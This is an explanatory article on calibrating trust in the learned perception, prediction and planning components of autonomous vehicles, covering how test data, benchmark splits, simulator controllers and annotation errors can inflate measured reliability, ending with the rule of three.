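# Calibrating trust in the learned components of autonomous vehicles

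## Learned driving components and those who rely on them

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or bus in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. Programmers write part of that software rule by rule, and training on data produces the rest. For example, engineers collect many street photographs on which people have outlined every pedestrian, and a training algorithm adjusts millions of numbers in the program until its output matches the outlines. A part of the software produced this way is called a learning-enabled component, or learned component for short.

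Nobody can look at those millions of numbers and tell where the component will work and where it will fail. Developers therefore test it on validation data, which are examples they kept out of training. People who buy the vehicle or ride in it rely on experience, advertising and hearsay. Both groups can trust the component too much or too little. Trust calibration means matching their trust to how well the component actually works in each condition.

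### From the sensors to the steering

A common design splits the driving software into four modules, perception, prediction, planning and control, which run in that order many times a second.

Perception uses camera images, radar echoes and, on many vehicles, distance measurements from a laser scanner (lidar). It outputs a list of objects with their positions and speeds, such as a pedestrian 22 metres ahead, walking left at 1.4 metres per second. Each entry usually has a confidence score, which estimates how likely the entry is to be correct. Confidence calibration is the separate task of making those scores match how often the entries are correct. Prediction uses the list, the last second or two of movement and often a map to output the paths that each road user may follow over the next few seconds, with a probability for each, perhaps 80% for "crosses the road" and 20% for "stops at the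 kerb". Planning uses those paths and the route to produce a trajectory for the vehicle, which specifies where it should be at each moment and how fast it should be moving. Control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

If the pedestrian detector misses the woman at 22 metres, the prediction module has no path to forecast for her. The planner then receives a description of an empty lane and plans a path straight through it, which the controller follows to the centimetre. Three of the four modules have worked as their developers intended. In a strictly modular design, the later modules don't use the camera image, so nothing in their input shows that the detector missed her.

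Perception is nearly always learned, because nobody has managed to write rules that find pedestrians in pixels. Prediction is mostly learned too. Some planners search through candidate trajectories and score them with formulas that engineers wrote, others imitate recorded human driving, and many combine the two. Control mostly uses textbook control theory. Some developers train a single network to go from sensor data to trajectory, which removes most of the visible hand-overs between modules and leaves the people outside relying on one large learned component.

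*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (*J3016*, 2021), a recommended practice from the engineering association SAE International, provides the usual vocabulary for dividing the work between the vehicle and the human. It calls this work the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and classifying objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals, but not choosing the destination. Learned components are used mostly for detection and classification, so whoever is responsible for that part of the task must notice when those components fail.

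### Who holds which part of the task

The SAE scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. For questions of trust, what the person on board still has to do matters more than the level itself.

At Levels 1 and 2, the system assists the driver by steering, controlling speed, or both, while the driver supervises and does everything else. SAE International defines these roles by how the designers meant the system to work, rather than by what the person behind the wheel is doing, so a driver who has stopped watching the road is still the driver.

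At Level 3, conditional automation, the system performs the whole driving task within set limits, and a person must stay ready to take over. The standard example is a traffic-jam feature on a motorway. When the car reaches a crash scene the feature cannot handle, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person then steers around the wreck. Mercedes-Benz won German approval for such a system in 2021, for dense motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h.

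At Levels 4 and 5, which make driverless service possible, the system has to handle its own failures. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle develops a fault in a city centre, turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. The people inside are passengers and have no driving duties. Waymo has offered driverless rides in limited areas since 2020.

Automation levels apply to features rather than whole vehicles. The same car can run a Level 3 feature in a traffic jam and a Level 2 feature ten minutes later on the open motorway, and its owner has to know which is on.

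Every feature short of Level 5 has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions in which its designers intended it to work. A domain might be "motorways with a central barrier, daylight, no snow, below 60 km/h". Only evidence can show whether each learned component actually works throughout the domain, and that evidence comes from data gathered in particular places at particular times.

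Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions represented in the data and those the vehicle meets in use. Sometimes only the proportions differ, as when a tenth of the images show night but half of the driving happens at night. Sometimes a condition is missing altogether, so the data contain no information about how the component will behave in it. Shift can occur well inside the operational design domain, because the data may include little rain even if the domain includes it. In a survey of ways autonomous systems can inform their users' trust, *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) point out that developers expect such systems to perform regularly on data never seen before, and that it is rarely obvious whether the new data fit the assumptions made at design time.

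### A false sense of trust

In November 2025, Betty Cheng, a software engineering researcher at Michigan State University, named three sources of uncertainty that make it hard to vouch for systems with learned components in *Multidisciplinary Model-Based Approaches to Assurance for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. The first is the physical environment, where dirt on the road or the lens can hide lane markings. The second is the cyber environment, from network load to deliberate attack. The third is the data used to train and validate the components. Uncertainty in this data can make the components fail unexpectedly and can also give "a false sense of trust" to stakeholders and to other components that interact with the learned ones.

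A stakeholder here is anyone who relies on a learned component or is responsible for it. Cheng's *Be careful what you wish for...When should we trust AI?* gave almost the same list two years before the 2025 one, but its last item was uncertainty in how components interact when a system reconfigures itself, where the 2025 list has the data.

Suppose a developer collects images in a region without snow and splits them into training and validation sets. The missing snow leaves the detector weak in snow, and it also hides that weakness, because the validation score stays high when the validation set contains no snow. Cheng describes the problem but gives no figure for how often it happens or how large the false trust becomes.

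### What each of them does with trust

Trust has consequences only through what somebody does with it, and the parties around a learned component do very different things.

The planner assigns a weight to the detector's output. If the weight is high, the vehicle drives at full speed through a lane the detector reports as empty; if it is lower, the vehicle slows until a second sensor confirms the report. The driver of a supervised car watches the road or looks away, and the user of a Level 3 feature reads a book and counts on the system to issue a request to intervene. A passenger accepts or declines the ride and can decide little after that. Another road user may step onto a crossing because the approaching robotaxi has always stopped before. The developer releases a new software version or holds it back. An assessor, who judges the safety evidence, approves, restricts or refuses the system,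 and a regulator does much the same for a whole class of vehicles.

Israelsen and Ahmed cite earlier work on transport systems which found that engineers, operators and passengers trust at different levels. For example, an engineer may know how often the car's detector misses cyclists at dusk, while a passenger probably does not know that the car has a detector.

For all but the planner, "trust" has its ordinary meaning. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, define it as a user's belief that a system will behave as expected in a scenario with some risk and uncertainty. A planner has no beliefs and nothing to lose, so Cheng's phrase about a false sense of trust in interacting components can only be an analogy. The analogy is useful up to a point, since the weight a planner gives to a detector's output should match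 how often that output is right, just as a driver's expectation should. But boredom and gossip don't affect a planner, and a near miss makes it more cautious only if a developer has built in some mechanism for that. The weight comes from the people who wrote or trained the planner, so when it "overtrusts" a detector, some developer has misjudged the detector and built the misjudgement into the software.

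### Trust, reliance and the match between them

Most of this literature builds on the definitions in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review in *Human Factors*. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability", and reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences a person's intention to rely on the automation, which in turn influences whether they do. Workload, lack of time, the effort of switching the automation on and the person's confidence in doing the job by hand can also affect each step. A driver who trusts the lane-keeping feature may leave it off because the trip is short, while an exhausted driver may rely on a feature that she does not much trust.

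A component's reliability is how often it does its task correctly under stated conditions, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Overtrust is trust above what reliability in the current conditions warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust below that level. They connect overtrust with misuse and undertrust with disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost any benefit the controllers offered.

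Researchers have not always distinguished trust from reliance. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no single accepted definition of appropriate trust and reported that it is often confused with appropriate reliance. One early study it covers defined trust calibration as the relation between a user's reliance and a system's reliability, which leaves out the user's attitude.

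Lee and See break the match between trust and capability down into three properties.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a component matches its capability overall. A driver who expects the emergency braking to brake for 99 of 100 stopped cars, when it brakes for 85, has poorly calibrated trust.

Resolution is how finely a driver's trust varies with a component's capability. Suppose heavy rain halves a detector's range and the driver, who has noticed the rain, becomes only slightly more careful. The driver's trust has poor resolution because a large change in capability has produced only a small change in trust.

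Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function and a particular moment. A driver with high functional specificity trusts the cruise control to keep its distance from a moving truck but not from a cardboard box lying in the lane. If the driver also has high temporal specificity, that trust drops when the road turns toward a low sun and recovers once the sun is behind the car.

Liebherr and colleagues set a stricter standard. They define a user's trust as calibrated for a scenario when it matches the system's trustworthiness in that scenario, and trust in the system as a whole as calibrated only when this holds for all users and scenarios. Probably no vehicle on the road meets this standard, but the definition is still useful because it rules out the habit of treating calibration as a single overall figure.

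### The trust gap

A little arithmetic makes the danger of the overall figure plain. For a condition *c*, let *R(c)* be the component's reliability, the share of cases in which it does its task correctly. Let *T(c)* be trust on the same scale, the share of cases in which a person expects it to. The trust gap is

G(c) = T(c) − R(c)

A positive gap is overtrust and a negative gap is undertrust. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) uses a gap of this form in a chatbot experiment and counts it as a mismatch only when its size exceeds a tolerance of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the scenario.

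Suppose a driver uses a pedestrian detector and does half of her driving at night. She has noticed that the detector is good but imperfect, and she always expects it to be right nine times in ten.

| Condition | Share of driving | Reliability | Trust | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50% | 0.98 | 0.90 | −0.08 |
| Night | 50% | 0.82 | 0.90 | +0.08 |
| Average | | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The driver misjudges the detector every time she drives, even though the gap between the miss rate she expects and the actual rate averages zero. A survey about the system in general would therefore show perfect calibration. By day she hovers over the brake needlessly. At night she expects the detector to miss one pedestrian in ten, but it misses nearly one in five. These errors cancel only in the average, because her extra caution by day does not protect the pedestrians the car fails to detect at night.

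The average can also suggest the wrong correction. If the same driver does 80% of her driving by day, the weighted gap is −0.048, which looks like mild undertrust. A manufacturer who reassured her on that basis would worsen her overtrust at night. Averaging the absolute gaps keeps them from cancelling and gives 0.08 in both cases, but the result still depends on choosing the right conditions to measure. Suppose the night figure of 0.82 is an average of 0.90 on lit streets and 0.74 on unlit roads, in equal shares. Then her trust is exactly right on lit streets but 0.16 too high on unlit roads, where she also has more trouble seeing pedestrians herself.

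### Whether trust is a number at all

The subtraction is valid only if trust is a quantity on the same scale as reliability, which many researchers would dispute. Israelsen and Ahmed state that trust is not a single, objectively measurable quantity. It has several dimensions, including a general disposition to trust machines, belief in the rules and institutions behind them, and beliefs about the competence of the particular machine, so two drivers with the same total could differ on every dimension.

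Research on trust questionnaires supports this objection. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what scores on an established nine-item trust questionnaire mean in general. They surveyed 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 about payment by face, and also asked each person to pick one of seven descriptions, from complete distrust to complete trust. The seven descriptions did not separate cleanly in both surveys, and the researchers had to merge them into four. They warn against comparing scores between studies, because the scores depend on the context and on the material people see beforehand. Neither survey concerned driving, but a driver's rating of "five out of seven" is unlikely to have a more stable meaning.

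The *CRiDiT* experiment shows what can go wrong when someone subtracts trustworthiness from trust. Ding and colleagues had fifteen people work with a chatbot while software kept a running estimate of each person's trust and another of the chatbot's trustworthiness. All fifteen sessions began in undertrust, before anyone had typed a word. The chatbot's starting value of 0.925 came from its score on a general knowledge test, while the participants' starting values, which averaged 0.658, came from a questionnaire about their attitudes, so the gap resulted from comparing two unrelated scales. Ding and colleagues conclude that the difference between two such numbers does not show what produced each of them, so nobody can tell from it which one needs correcting. With fifteen participants and hand-entered evidence, the experiment establishes little about people in general, but this lesson does not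 depend on the sample.

The best reply is to measure what people do. Israelsen and Ahmed regard behaviour as the more objective guide, since people rate their trust inconsistently and can report different levels of it while acting alike. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust without a corresponding change in their behaviour. They would calibrate the behaviour directly. This is practical in a car, where a cabin camera can record how long the driver's eyes leave the road, and the vehicle can log how soon she brakes and when she switches the feature off. The objection hardly applies to the planner, which has no state of mind but whose trust is easier to quantify. If engineers wrote the rule that weights the detector's output, they can read the weight directly. If the planner is learned, they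 can vary the input and record how the trajectory changes.

Behaviour is also an ambiguous measure of trust. A driver may look away because she trusts the car or because a child is crying in the back seat, and a passenger's decision to board a robotaxi shows only that he accepted the ride, not how much he trusts the car. Lee and See list factors that come between trust and reliance, and because of these factors an observer cannot infer trust from reliance. This may not matter much for safety, because looking away can lead to a crash whatever the reason for it. The important comparison is then between reliance and reliability across conditions, which requires no trust score. For example, a study could test whether drivers keep their eyes on the road longer at night, when the detector misses more, than by day.

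## How gaps in driving data inflate measured reliability

Comparing a driver's reliance on a component with the component's reliability requires measuring that reliability. Developers do this by running the component on validation data and counting how often its output matches the correct answers, which human annotators usually supply. They use the resulting percentage to choose between software versions, assessors see it in the safety evidence, and buyers see some form of it in advertising. If the percentage overstates the component's reliability, even a careful reader of the evidence will trust the component too much.

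### Rare conditions carry little weight

An overall test score is a weighted average. If a share *w(c)* of the test cases comes from condition *c*, and *R(c)* is again the reliability there, then

score = Σ w(c) × R(c)

where the sum runs over every condition in the test set. Suppose a pedestrian detector finds 99% of pedestrians by day and 80% at night, and 95% of the test cases come from daytime. The developer reports 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 98.05%. A vehicle that does half its driving at night, and meets pedestrians as often then as by day, gets 0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 89.5%. The developer expects the detector to miss about one pedestrian in 50, and on this vehicle it misses more than one in ten.

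The detector's day and night reliability figures are both correct here, and only their weights are wrong. With two conditions, the inflation equals the error in the daytime share multiplied by the difference in reliability: (0.95 − 0.50) × (0.99 − 0.80) = 0.0855, or 8.55 percentage points. A shortage of night images therefore doesn't inflate the score of a detector that works equally well in the dark. Having no night images at all is worse, because the developer then reports 99% while the reliability on this vehicle could be anywhere from 49.5% to 99.5%, and no calculation from the test results can narrow that range.

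The weights also influence what developers work on. Raising the daytime figure from 99% to 99.5% adds 0.475 points to the reported score, while raising the night figure from 80% to 85% adds only 0.25. A team trying to raise the score will therefore work on daytime driving, even though the night improvement is worth ten times as much on the road.

nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded drives from Boston and Singapore that researchers often use to test planners, has a similar problem. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) calculated that 73.9% of the data is straight driving and that turns make up about 13% of the evaluation scenes. They built a simple planner that turns camera images into a trajectory, then trained a second version that also had to learn the layout of lanes and road edges. They counted how often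 each version's planned path would have hit another road user.

| Planner | All scenes | Going straight | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the map task | 0.59% | 0.40% | 2.25% |
| With the map task | 0.89% | 0.91% | 0.78% |

Anyone who chose by the "all scenes" column would drop the map task, even though it cut collisions in turns by about two thirds. The data include few turns, so the collision rates for turns are rough, but the weights would produce this kind of reversal.

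Developers can avoid this by reporting results separately for each condition and reweighting them to match the driving they expect. To do this, they need to know which condition each test case belongs to and how much the vehicle will drive in each condition. Rare conditions have few test cases, so their figures are uncertain and developers learn little about very rare failures. A single figure for night driving also still averages lit and unlit roads, as in the earlier trust-gap example.

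### Measuring what the data cover

Developers use coverage measures to look for driving conditions missing from the data. The simplest measure is a checklist of conditions drawn from the operational design domain, with the number of recordings for each.

A dataset can include every pair of driving conditions and still lack most of the full combinations. Three kinds of light (day, dusk, night), four kinds of weather (clear, rain, fog, snow) and five types of road give 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 combinations but only 12 + 15 + 20 = 47 pairs, such as "night and snow" or "snow and motorway". Twenty well-chosen recordings can include all 47 pairs, so a developer could truthfully claim complete pairwise coverage with 40 of the 60 combinations missing. Adding four levels of traffic density raises the number of combinations to 240. Since full coverage soon becomes impractical, developers often settle for covering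 pairs or triples and hope that failures seldom require four conditions at once.

A checklist also cannot include features that nobody thought of, such as a dirty lens or a pedestrian in a costume. One recording of a snowy night is enough to tick the box, but far too little to measure reliability in those conditions. A checklist also requires someone to have noted the conditions of each drive. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja and colleagues (2023) wanted to divide the recordings of Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset, into parts with a similar mix of conditions, but the dataset does not include that information.

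### Test streets the component has already seen

Lilja and colleagues studied a different flaw, which no checklist of conditions would reveal. nuScenes covers about 5 square kilometres and Argoverse 2 about 17, so the recording cars drove the same streets repeatedly. Both datasets keep each drive entirely in the training set or entirely in a test set. This prevents the same passing car from appearing in both, which is what matters for a detector of moving objects. But kerbs and lane markings stay in place between drives, so the same ones can appear in both sets.

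Overlap between the places in the training and test data can inflate measured reliability in online mapping, the task of working out the lane lines, road edges and crossings around the vehicle from its sensors, without a stored map. Lilja and colleagues found that 79.4% of validation samples and 85.5% of test samples in the nuScenes dataset lay within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the figures were 45.0% and 41.9%. A component can do well on such samples by recognising the place from a building or traffic sign and reproducing the map it learned there.

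They redrew the boundaries so that training and test samples came from separate streets in the same cities, and retrained several mapping components. In a harder version, they tested on other cities or districts. The scores below are MapTRv2's mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives credit for lines drawn close to their true position. MapTRv2 scored highest of the camera-based components they tested on the original nuScenes split.

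| Dataset | Original split | Separate streets | Other cities or districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

Two further results suggest that much of the original score came from memorization. After training on the original split, one component correctly drew a side road that no camera image showed and a lane divider hidden behind trucks. Lilja and colleagues also gave MapTRv2 four times as many images from the same nuScenes drives. This raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original split and by at most 0.7 on separate streets.

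The ranking of the components hardly changed, so the flawed split would have been enough to find the best one, but deciding how far to trust a component requires the score itself. Some design lessons also changed. For example, training MapTRv2 to estimate depth had looked useful on the original nuScenes split but gave no significant gain when tested on separate streets.

Remembering streets is useful for a robotaxi that drives the same few every day, as long as those streets stay the same. But a vehicle needs online mapping most where the street has changed since it was recorded, for instance after roadworks have moved the lanes, and there a remembered map is wrong. Splitting the training and test data by street keeps remembered streets out of the test but leaves other similarities. The streets of one city share paint, signs and building styles, and the recording cars carry the same sensors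 everywhere. Performance drops further in other cities, which shows that some of these similarities matter, but the data cover too few cities to predict how large the drop would be in a new one.

### Scoring well without looking

A component can also pass a test without using the skill the test is meant to measure. The usual nuScenes test for planners gives the planner the sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive and takes its plan for the next three seconds. Software then measures how far the plan is from the human driver's path and checks whether the plan would have hit anything. Researchers call this open-loop testing because the plan doesn't affect the next image the planner receives, which was recorded from wherever the human drove.

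*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, May 2023) describes a small neural network that received the car's past path, speed and similar measurements, but no camera or lidar data. The network's average error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used cameras or lidar.

Li and colleagues objected that a human driver had produced the past path, so it might reveal part of the answer. They removed it and kept the speed, acceleration, heading and a command such as "turn left". The network was still only 0.35 metres off on average. They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two well-known planners that learn the whole process from camera image to trajectory. UniAD was off by 0.46 metres and VAD by 0.37 when their planning stage also received the car's own motion. Without any motion input, their errors rose to 1.03 and 1.25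 metres. A rule that continued straight ahead at the current speed was more accurate than both of these versions, with an error of 0.83 metres.

Li and colleagues then replaced all of VAD's camera images with blanks. Its detection and mapping scores fell to zero, but its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they restored the images and changed VAD's input to indicate that the car was standing still, the error rose to 6.16 metres. VAD was mostly extending the car's current motion, which is nearly always correct on a dataset full of straight roads.

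Another proposed measure, how often the plan crosses a kerb, separates the planners better. The sightless network crosses kerbs in 2.93% of cases and UniAD in 1.59%, while the straight-ahead rule does so in 8.62%. However, VAD's rate improved from 2.47% to 1.23% when its input wrongly indicated that the car was stationary, because a stationary car doesn't cross kerbs. UniAD's optional last step, which adjusts the plan to avoid other road users, lowered collisions from 0.62% to 0.51%. That would look like a safety improvement on its own, but the step also raised kerb crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

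### How far accuracy falls in bad weather

The same experiments show roughly how much a distribution shift can reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues added computer-generated snow, fog, glare and rain to the camera images and ran VAD on them without retraining it. Higher scores are better for detection and mapping, and lower values are better in the other two columns.

| Camera images | Detection score | Mapping score | Planning error | Collisions |
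|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45.5 | 47.0 | 0.37 m | 0.33% |
| Glare | 41.7 | 38.3 | 0.44 m | 0.26% |
| Snow | 36.1 | 29.4 | 0.45 m | 0.32% |
| Fog | 34.3 | 29.4 | 0.45 m | 0.30% |
| Rain | 29.1 | 13.0 | 0.45 m | 0.29% |
| Blank | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.46 m | 0.54% |

Artificial rain cut VAD's detection score by more than a third and its mapping score by almost three quarters. Its planning results barely changed, and collisions fell slightly. VAD was hardly using its cameras to plan in any weather, so an assessor who saw only the planning and collision results might wrongly conclude that it copes well with rain.

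These figures describe one planner from 2023 under artificial weather, so they don't establish typical losses for current vehicles. Real rain also lengthens braking distances, changes how other people drive and leaves drops on the lens. More generally, the size of the loss depends heavily on the task and the condition. Glare reduced VAD's detection score by about 8%, while moving MapTRv2 to unfamiliar cities or districts reduced its nuScenes mapping score by 70%. Developers therefore can't apply a standard correction to clear-weather results. They can only measure the loss by testing under each shift, and they need a separate test to check whether the component's confidence scores fall along with its accuracy.

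### Letting the planner drive

Interactive, or closed-loop, testing shows the consequences of a driving plan. A simulator moves the car according to the plan, draws the new scene and lets the other road users respond. Many researchers use Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the open-source simulator CARLA. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each offence. For example, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7.

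*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives four reasons why simulator tests and tests on recorded driving disagree. In a simulator, a planner must handle the situations its own mistakes create, whereas a recorded test always returns it to the human driver's path. Recorded tests often penalise a sensible manoeuvre because the human chose another one. They also usually ignore traffic offences and the reactions of other road users. Simulator results depend on the simulator's physics, on chance, and on the controller that turns a plan into steering.

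In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared planners' published errors on recorded drives (open-loop) with their published closed-loop driving scores. Across seven planners, the rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with a better score. Seven planners are too few to distinguish this correlation from zero. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

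NAVSIM, a benchmark that still uses recorded drives but measures different things, gave a much better result. It follows each plan for four seconds and scores it on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Across eight planners, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. This supports the view in *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) that recorded tests are still useful and that the real problem is the choice of test data and measures.

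Even so, the comparison covers only eight planners, and the two rankings differ in places. SafeDrive has the best collision record of the eight on NAVSIM, but it ranks third there overall and fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower simulator ranking to Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own description, the scoring rules used for this comparison count slow driving in a separate efficiency measure.

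A recording cannot show how much progress a planner loses by driving cautiously. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway work zones, contains both real recordings and simulated scenes. Its two planners had almost equal driving scores in the simulator, but one got further along its routes by driving more aggressively, while the other committed fewer offences. The recorded test cannot show this difference because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

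Interactive tests can also make a planner look more reliable than it is. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues examined Bench2Drive's default controller in *Comfortably Stuck*, an October 2026 preprint. The controller calculates one steering angle from the planner's path and another that points at the next target on the route. It uses the second whenever that angle is smaller, or when the car has strayed too far from its path. In some scenarios it used the second angle in more than half of all frames, so the test software did much of the steering.

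With this switched off, UniAD's driving score on a standard subset of ten routes fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and it no longer finished any route without an offence. VAD's score barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. A program that ignored all sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the targets scored 48.57 under the default rules, within five points of both planners. Ten routes are a small sample, but such a large drop in one planner and none in the other means that readers cannot compare default scores without knowing what was steering the car.

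Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found that the test itself made both planners, UniAD and VAD, look worse than they were. It had created a distribution shift by placing the target point roughly ten times as far from the car as in the training data, where it was usually about 5 metres ahead. When they moved the point closer, UniAD's score recovered to 26.06 and VAD's rose to 59.32.

Some researchers combine the two approaches. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the other vehicles follow paths recorded in real traffic while a simulator generates what the tested car sees. The tested car's decisions affect where it goes and what it sees next, but the other vehicles never react to it.

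| Test | Other road users | What the planner sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drive | Recorded | Recorded images | Effects of the planner's own errors |
| DriveE2E | Recorded | Simulated images | Reactions of other road users |
| Full simulation | Simulated, can react | Simulated images | Differences between simulated and real streets |

The survey recommends using at least one test based on real recordings and one in which other road users react to the vehicle. This is sensible because the two kinds of test have different weaknesses, as the table shows. But using both doesn't help with a situation that appears in neither the recordings nor the simulated routes.

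### Counting kilometres or counting changes

An average can mislead even when the test takes place on real roads in ordinary traffic, because it depends on what the testers choose to count. Intelligent speed assistance, compulsory on new cars in the European Union since July 2024, shows drivers the current speed limit. It usually combines a stored map with a camera and a learned component that reads signs. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, a system gains approval if it has the right limit for at least 90% of the distance driven.

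Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also checked whether the system was right each time the speed limit changed. The magazine Auto Express reported that its team drove an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y for just over 4,500 miles over more than three weeks. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) gives the results for the best and worst cars. The worst, which Autocar identifies as the MG, had the right limit for 91.3% of the distance but after only 74.3% of the changes. The best scored 98.39% and 90.3%. Thatcham disregarded delays of up to two seconds, so delays that short do not explain the lower scores after changes.

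The MG was wrong after 25.7% of speed limit changes and for 8.7% of the distance. The two figures would have been about equal if errors had been equally common on long and short stretches and had lasted until the next change. So either the system often corrected itself before the next change, or its errors were mostly on short stretches, as in towns where the limit changes every few streets. A long motorway drive adds many correct kilometres and very few changes.

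The figure for changes is more useful to a driver who checks the display after passing a sign. It matters even more if the adaptive cruise control follows the displayed limit, because a wrong reading can then make the car brake or accelerate. But this figure counts a mistake that lasts 100 metres the same as one that lasts 5 kilometres, and neither figure reflects how wrong the reading was. All three cars sometimes showed limits that are not legal in Britain, including 5 and 100 mph. A Thatcham engineer suggested filtering these out, which is easy but would not catch a reading of 30 mph in a 20 mph street.

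Thatcham also judges 74.3% too low for most drivers to accept, but Awan cites no survey of drivers to support this. Three cars are also a small sample, although Thatcham considers their systems representative of a tenth of the systems in new cars.

Approval rules also cover a narrow range of conditions. The *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (European Commission, 2021) requires systems to recognise numerical speed limit signs at least when the sign is undamaged, uncovered and in clear view for a full second, with no blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. A system can meet this requirement without anyone knowing how it handles a faded sign in heavy rain.

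Euro NCAP (2024), which issues Europe's safety star ratings, included both measures in a draft protocol. A car earns two points for scoring above 80% by distance and two more for scoring above 80% by change. The test covers at least 2,000 kilometres of public road in several countries, by day and night. On Thatcham's figures, the MG would earn only the two points for distance.

Counting by time causes a similar problem. Bench2Drive also has a comfort score, which divides each route into one-second pieces and counts those without harsh acceleration, jerking or turning. Every second that a car waits behind an obstacle therefore counts as comfortable. Across eight planners, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between this score and the time spent stationary. The correlation fell to 0.06 when they corrected some programming errors and scored comfort per metre driven instead.

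### Errors in the answer key

Each of these scores depends on somebody knowing the right answer. The Euro NCAP draft qualifies its two accuracy thresholds with the footnote "Assuming perfect ground truth", which is a strong assumption for pedestrians in dark images.

The effect of missing annotations on measured reliability depends on which people the annotators overlook. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians appear in a set of night images and the detector finds 800 of them, but annotators working from the same images outline only 900. If the annotators overlooked people at random, the detector finds about 720 of those 900, and its measured reliability is still 80%. But annotators and detectors tend to miss the same people, such as those in dark clothes far from a street lamp. If all 800 people the detector found are among the 900, its measured reliability rises to 89%. Annotating from lidar as well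 as the images would catch some of the missing people, but not those hidden from both sensors.

Tests of planners on recorded drives use the human's driving as the reference for correct behaviour. The second version of NAVSIM therefore does not penalise a plan for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke. This is reasonable when the human had to cross a line to get around a parked van, but too generous when the human was driving badly. The reference can also contain errors. Li and colleagues found that ST-P3, a planner that others often use for comparison, had used partly incorrect paths in both training and evaluation, so they built a new planner to compare against.

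Annotators also decide which differences a test can reveal. If they label every person simply as "pedestrian", nobody can tell from the results whether the detector finds children as often as adults, or people in wheelchairs as often as people on foot. If a detector finds 99% of adults and 80% of children, and children make up 5% of pedestrians both in the test and on the road, its overall score of 98.05% correctly measures how often it finds pedestrians on the road, and reweighting would not change it. The detector still misses one child in five, and the developer will see that only if the annotators recorded which pedestrians were children.

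## What a failure-free test record can prove

A developer can fix all of these problems with the test data and still not know how reliable a detector is. The night images might now match the streets the vehicle will use, the annotators might have outlined everybody, and the detector might find all 300 pedestrians. But 300 pedestrians are too few to reliably expose a detector that misses one in 200, which would still get a perfect score on more than a fifth of such tests.

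### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that the detector misses a pedestrian. Assume that *p* is the same for every pedestrian and that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance of finding one pedestrian is then 1 − p, and the chance of finding *n* in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a test with 300 pedestrians this gives:

| True miss rate | Chance of 300 finds in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
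| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

A clean run is good evidence against a miss rate of 2%, which would almost never produce one, and hardly any evidence against 0.1%. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, which means they reject any miss rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the 95% upper bound, and it solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

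Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a detector misses none of n pedestrians in a test, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its miss rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. With 300 pedestrians and no misses, the bound is 3/300, so the detector may still miss up to 1% of pedestrians at night. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 pedestrians without a miss, and 0.01% takes 30,000. If a driver's car has correctly stopped for 30 pedestrians without a failure, the bound is about 10%.

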